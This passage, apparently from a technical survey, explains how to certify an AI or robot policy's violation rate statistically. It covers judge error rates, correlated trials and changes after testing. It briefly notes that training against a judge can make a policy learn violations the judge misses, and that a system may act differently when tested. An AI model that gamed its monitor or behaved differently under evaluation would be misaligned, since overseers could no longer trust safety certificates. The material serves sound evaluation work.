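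Prinster and colleagues' guarantee averages over possible sets of calibration data as well as over new situations. Suppose a procedure deploys a policy with a 1% violation rate for 90% of possible datasets, and one with a 10% rate for the other 10%. Its average risk is 1.9%, so it meets a 2% limit on average. Yet one in ten companies that use it will deploy a policy with a violation rate five times the limit. That is twice the share that δ = 0.05 would allow to exceed the limit by any amount.

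By Markov's inequality, an average risk of 2% ensures only that the deployed policy's violation rate is at most 40% with 95% probability. To guarantee a violation rate of at most 2% with the same probability this way, the average risk would have to be at most 0.1%.

With 1,000 equally weighted rounds and a 2% limit, the calibration step allows 19 violations, because (19 + 1)/1,001 is just under 2%. The exact bound at δ = 0.05 allows only 12.

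Jin and Egami's *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) controls an average of this kind for individual treatments. Its rule treats a person only if the data give strong enough evidence that the treatment won't leave that person worse off. The probability that the next person is both treated and harmed is then at most α. With α = 5%, at most 50 people in 1,000 are harmed on average. If the rule treats only 60 of those 1,000, the guarantee still allows most of those treated to be harmed. Jin and Egami note that treating a random 5% of people would also satisfy the guarantee, so how useful the rule is depends on how well it identifies the people who benefit.

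A limit on average risk is reasonable when a company makes many similar decisions and can tolerate an occasional bad one. It also gives up less performance. When Prinster and colleagues filtered false claims out of medical answers, an average-risk version of their method kept more of the true claims than Learn then Test, which limits risk with probability 1 − δ. But a company certifying a single policy that will drive 146,000 rounds a year has only one dataset. If that dataset happens to make the policy look safer than it is, a limit on risk averaged over the datasets the company might have had offers little protection.

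## Errors in the labels and changes after the test

All the bounds so far assume that every run is labeled correctly, that the runs are independent, and that the policy and its surroundings do not change after the test. The error level δ limits only the chance that an unlucky sample leads to a wrong verdict, so if one of these assumptions is wrong, more data can make a wrong verdict more likely. A judge that misses violations causes false acceptance, and one that flags harmless runs causes false rejection. Correlated runs make both errors more likely, while changes after the test mainly make an acceptance less reliable.

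### When the judge misses violations

People can rarely watch every run, so a camera system, a set of rules or a language model usually does the labelling. Let s be this judge's catch rate, the probability that it flags a violating run, and f its false-flag rate, the probability that it flags a harmless one. If a share p of runs break the rule, the judge flags a share

q = s·p + f·(1 − p).

The last term is never negative, so q is at least s·p, and therefore

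p ≤ q/s.

Suppose the judge flags none of the robot's 1,000 rounds. At δ = 0.05, the upper bound on the flagged rate q is 0.3%. If the judge catches only 60% of violations, the true rate may be as high as 0.3/0.6 = 0.5%. With a limit of 0.4%, a verifier who takes the flagged rate as the true rate would certify a policy that may be over the limit. More rounds would not help, because a policy with a true rate of 0.5% has a flagged rate of 0.3%, and a large enough test would almost always certify it.

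The catch rate is also an estimate. If the company stages 100 close passes and the judge flags 60, the verifier splits δ equally between a lower bound on s, which is 49.7%, and an upper bound on q, which rises to 0.37%. The bound on the true rate is then 0.74%. If the company stages only 20 close passes and the judge flags 12, the bound is 1.02%. With the 100 staged passes, certifying a 0.5% limit takes about 1,480 rounds without a flag, compared with 598 for a perfect judge.

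### Measuring the catch rate

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) made 416 copies of 193 correct runs by AI agents that use electronic health records. Each copy had one planted error, such as the wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory check. Six language models then judged the copies and the originals.

When the judges saw only the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs, and they flagged faulty runs no more often if the error left the answer unchanged. Reporting only the catch rate would have made it look as if they had found more than half of these errors, which they couldn't see. When they could see the agent's actions and the record system's responses, they flagged only 6–8% of correct runs. They flagged faulty runs about 80 percentage points more often than the originals when the error left the answer unchanged, and 59–69 points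 more often when the error changed it.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) found the same illusion in a simulated support desk, where a judge appeared to catch 34–76% of faults that it had no way of seeing. Mohammadi recommends reporting the flag rate on faulty runs minus the rate on their clean originals. If a judge flagged half of the clean runs in such a trial but none of the 1,000 real rounds, it is behaving differently in the real rounds, so the verifier can't use the catch rate measured in the trial.

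An average catch rate can also hide a type of error that the judge never catches. The automatic grader that came with Ghafouri's benchmark accepted all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check. Unless the planted errors have the same mix of types as the real ones, the verifier should use the lowest catch rate among the types. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a plain language-model judge missed 44% of the safety violations that a fuller system found using action records and server logs. The true share may be higher, because the 44% leaves out violations that both systems missed.

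Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe a food-ordering agent whose automatic gate failed none of 100 test conversations, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. In a set of 220 conversations, a language model wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, but the gate reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no correction can recover the true rate from a gate that flags nothing. This is right for their gate, which caught none of the 23 known defects, so the lower bound on its catch rate is zero. It isn't right for every judge that flags nothing, because the 0.5% bound is valid if the judge is known to catch 60% of violations.

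### Checkers that are reliable only when they object

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, the source of the earlier catch rates for public tests and puzzle checks, also measured how often each verdict was right:

| Checker | Answers it calls wrong that are wrong | Answers it passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests of programs | 100% | 20–67% |
| Constraint checks on logic puzzles | 100% | 73–78% |
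| Language model on olympiad problems | 96–97% | 44–46% |

The 100% figures follow from the design, since a correct answer can't fail these checks. The share of wrong answers among those that pass depends heavily on the share of wrong answers among all those tested. On two sets of programming problems, the tests caught 88% and 91% of the wrong programs from the same model, yet 65% and 21% of the passing programs were wrong. These rates imply that about 94% of all programs were wrong on the first set and 75% on the second.

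A verifier therefore needs the judge's catch rate, which doesn't depend directly on that mix. One of the olympiad judges caught only 9% of wrong answers. If a judge catches violations at that rate and flags none in 1,000 runs, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 3.3%, even if the judge's flags are nearly always right.

*No Free Checker* describes a broader pattern across verifiers for robot policies, which get their judgments from people, written rules, trained models or the policy's own internal signals. The less effort verdicts take, and the earlier and more often they come, the less a high score shows about the task. For example, a policy's own confidence takes almost no effort to read, but it is also high for failures that the policy doesn't detect. This comparison is qualitative, so it can't replace measuring a particular judge's catch rate.

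The survey also criticises the usual evidence for a judge, its rate of agreement with people. In *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of everyday conversations with AI models, the judge matched manual safety labels on 269 of 300 runs, or 89.7%. That rate doesn't show how many of the 31 disagreements were missed violations and how many were false flags. If exactly 31 of the runs were unsafe, a judge that never flagged anything would get the same score. Agreement also depends on the kind of run. The accuracy of one verifier in the survey differed by eight points between recorded and model-generated video.

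Human labels contain errors too. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of annotators gave the same safety label to only 128 of 160 agent runs. In Zhang and colleagues' study, two annotators labeled the same 80 conversations. One found 15 defects and the other found 9, with 8 in common.

### When the judge flags harmless runs

For a rejection, the verifier needs a lower bound on p. The catch rate s is at most 1, so q ≤ p + f·(1 − p), which rearranges to

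p ≥ (q − f)/(1 − f).

Accepting a policy thus requires a lower bound on the catch rate, and rejecting one requires an upper bound on the false-flag rate.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) reports on a judge that flags too many answers. It flagged 287 of 855 answers from AI agents with memory. A human annotator found 175 of those answers unsafe, plus 2 that the judge had missed. Suppose the limit is 25% and the answers are independent. The flagged rate is 33.6% with a lower bound of about 31%, so a verifier who trusts the flags rejects the agents. By the human labels, the unsafe rate is 20.7% with an upper bound of about 23%, so the agents pass. The judge flagged 112 of the 678 harmless answers, or 16.5%. Putting that rate into the formula lowers the bound from about 31% to about 17%, so the verifier no longer rejects the agents.

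With both error rates known, the verifier can also estimate the true rate itself:

p = (q − f)/(s − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists developed for screening tests. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) applied it to a scanner that flagged 26.1% of add-ons for AI agents as vulnerable. On a labelled sample, the scanner caught 52 of 63 vulnerable add-ons and wrongly flagged 8 of 137 harmless ones. The corrected rate is almost the same, 26.5%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel.

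The scanner's errors don't cancel out when few add-ons are vulnerable. If only 0.5% were vulnerable, the same scanner would flag about 6.2%, nearly all of them harmless. Even a perfect policy would appear to be far over a 2% limit.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, built the correction into a certification test. The test accepts a model only if the flagged rate is below f + (s − f)·b by a margin that allows for uncertainty in q, s and f. They describe the guarantee as valid for finite samples, but their proof uses a normal approximation and leaves error terms that disappear only as the samples grow. They acknowledge that the approximation may be imprecise for rare failures.

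They also derive a condition under which a judge's labels are more useful than the small human-labelled sample alone. With the scanner's error rates, a limit of 2% and a true violation rate of 1%, the condition fails by a factor of about ten. To meet it, the false-flag rate would have to be below roughly 0.1%, because even a small uncertainty about false flags is large compared with a 1% violation rate.

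It is usually simpler to have a person review every flagged run. Only confirmed violations then count, so the verifier has to correct for missed violations but not for false flags. If the judge flags 6% of 1,000 runs, the person reviews 60.

A measured error rate may not hold for a different policy. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing a judge's calibration on another model assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. The correction also becomes unstable when s and f are close together, because it divides by their difference.

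### Runs that go wrong together

Asking the same judge several times adds little information, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. In one set of tests in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from one model were equivalent to only 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings.

Runs can be correlated in the same way. Suppose the robot drives its 1,000 rounds on 20 days, 50 a day, and rain or crowds make close passes more likely all day. Let m be the number of rounds per day and ρ the correlation between two rounds on the same day. The variance of the total count then grows by a factor called the design effect:

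1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With ρ = 0.05, this is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, so the 1,000 rounds estimate the violation rate only as precisely as 290 independent rounds would.

The earlier rule for a 2% limit accepts at 12 or fewer violations and rejects at 29 or more. For a policy at the limit, the correlation raises the chance of acceptance from 3.8% to about 18%, and the chance of rejection from under 5% to about 15%. To bring false acceptance back under 5%, the verifier has to lower the acceptance cut-off to 7 violations. A policy with a true violation rate of 1% then passes about 39% of the time, down from 79%.

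These figures assume a beta-binomial model, in which each day has its own violation rate. Kaur recommends such a model instead of putting the effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula, because the design effect describes only the variance.

A verifier who doesn't know ρ can count each day as a single observation. Twenty days without a violation then give an upper bound of 13.9%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 independent rounds. Spreading the same 1,000 rounds over 200 days lowers the bound to 1.5%. Counting by day still assumes that the days are independent.

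Even a modest ρ can matter in practice. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) used 360 runs, ten for each of 36 facts. The correlation was 0.077, which gives a design effect of 1.69. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) notes that AI agents launched in one batch may be correlated because they share infrastructure or produce nearly the same output each time.

The report must also state what counts as one trial. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt. Readers can bound the share of prompts that produce a harmful response, but not the share of responses that are harmful, which matters more to users.

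### Changes after the test

A fixed policy's violation rate can change when its operating conditions change. Suppose 5% of the tested rounds passed a school, and the violation rate is 10% on those rounds and 0.5% on the others. The overall rate is about 1%. If a new contract sends 30% of rounds past a school, the overall rate rises to about 3.4%, well over a 2% limit. If the company recorded which rounds passed a school, the verifier can bound the two rates separately and recompute the overall bound for the new mix of rounds. Without such information, a clean test puts no limit on the rate under new conditions.

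Kaur compared two sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. The test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. Since the real requests came from ordinary use, the comparison doesn't show how well the test prompts represent deliberate attacks.

Retraining produces a different policy, and the old certificate doesn't cover it. If the company trains the policy to satisfy the judge, the judge's measured catch rate may no longer hold, because training favours violations that the judge misses. *No Free Checker* suggests scoring the policy before and after training with verifiers that weren't used in training. If the score improves a lot under the training judge but not under the others, the policy has probably learned to satisfy that judge.

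*Audit-First VAPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a method for deciding which training updates to trust, requires a new certificate whenever the source of the runs, the checker or its inputs change. Each certificate gets its own share of δ, the total allowed chance of a false acceptance. A company that releases twelve versions a year and wants at most a 5% chance of any false acceptance that year could set δ to 5% and give each version δ/12. If the limit on the failure rate is also 5%, each version then needs 107 clean runs instead of 59.

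A system may also behave differently when tested, so even a perfect test record may not describe its behaviour in use.

A reproduced violation is more durable evidence. Suppose engineers find that low sun makes the robot enter a railway crossing while the barrier is down, and they can make it happen again. This policy will still do this under those conditions even if the robot serves new customers or drives on quieter streets. Retraining may fix the fault, but the finding remains true of the old version, and engineers can use it to test the new one. Reproducing the violation also makes a labelling error unlikely.

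Kaur expresses this as a likelihood ratio. If a procedure produces a false finding 1% of the time, a reproduced violation raises the odds that the system is capable of it by a factor of 100. Finding no violations barely changes those odds, since a system capable of a violation may produce one only under unusual conditions.

A rejection based on a violation rate is less likely to remain valid when conditions change. If the robot exceeds its 2% limit because 30% of its rounds pass a school, it might meet the limit in a town with fewer schools.

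### From one run to thousands

A low violation rate per run can still mean many violations in use. At a rate of 0.1%, a policy that performs 10,000 runs has ten violations on average, and the chance of at least one is over 99.99%. For a 95% chance of no violations in 10,000 independent runs, the rate must be about one in 195,000. Certifying that rate at δ = 0.05 takes about 584,000 test runs without a violation, or 58 times the number of runs planned for use.

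For tasks with several steps, the calculation also depends on what happens after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues' earlier example of forty failed attempts comes from a published test of two Gemini 1.0 models. Its two certificates both keep the chance of finishing the task within B attempts to at most 1%, but they use different bounds, where p is the 8.8% success rate that the failures still allow on each step:

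| After a failure, the agent | Upper bound on the chance of finishing | Largest certified B |
|---|---|---|
| returns to the start | (B − 3) × p⁴ | 169 |
| keeps its progress | chance of at least 4 successes in B attempts | 10 |

An agent that has to restart after a failure needs four successes in a row, and in B attempts such a streak can begin at any of the first B − 3. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total. With 169 attempts at a success rate of 8.8%, it would then finish more than 99.9% of the time.

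Both results assume that the success rates measured from prepared starting points are upper limits on the rates in use, whatever has happened earlier in the task. This assumption can fail when the same cause affects every step. Suppose that in 8.8% of cases the agent has found a tool that makes every step succeed, and that otherwise it always fails. Separate tests of each step would show a success rate of 8.8%, but the agent would finish all four steps in four attempts 8.8% of the time, instead of the 0.006% obtained by multiplying the four rates.

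### What a certificate should state

Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 entries, including the exact counts, the trial unit, the correlation between trials, and the test's success rate on a system known to be dangerous. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with both an exact numerator and denominator. None of the documents reported how the trials depended on one another.

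For the delivery robot, a certificate might contain:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Policy | software version 4.2, with the speed limiter on |
| Claim | at most 2% of rounds include a close pass |
| Return | lower bound of 11 parcels per round, against a minimum of 10 |
| Conditions | town-centre pavements in daylight, March to September |
| Data | 1,000 fresh rounds, five a day on 200 days, number fixed in advance |
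| Result | 5 rounds with a confirmed close pass |
| Labels | camera system caught 90 of 100 staged close passes; a person reviewed every flag |
| Dependence | correlation of 0.01 within a day, design effect 1.04 |
| Selection | one policy, chosen on separate data; no earlier attempts |
| Error level and bound | δ = 0.05; true rate at most 1.4% |
| Scale | up to about 2,060 close passes a year at 400 rounds a day |
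| Expiry | any change to the software, sensors, judge or area of use |

The 1.4% is an upper bound of 1.16% on the rate of confirmed close passes divided by a lower bound of 82% on the catch rate, with each bound computed using half of δ. The small correlation barely changes the result. If the company had used logged data, the certificate would also need to include the share of the new policy's behaviour missing from the log.
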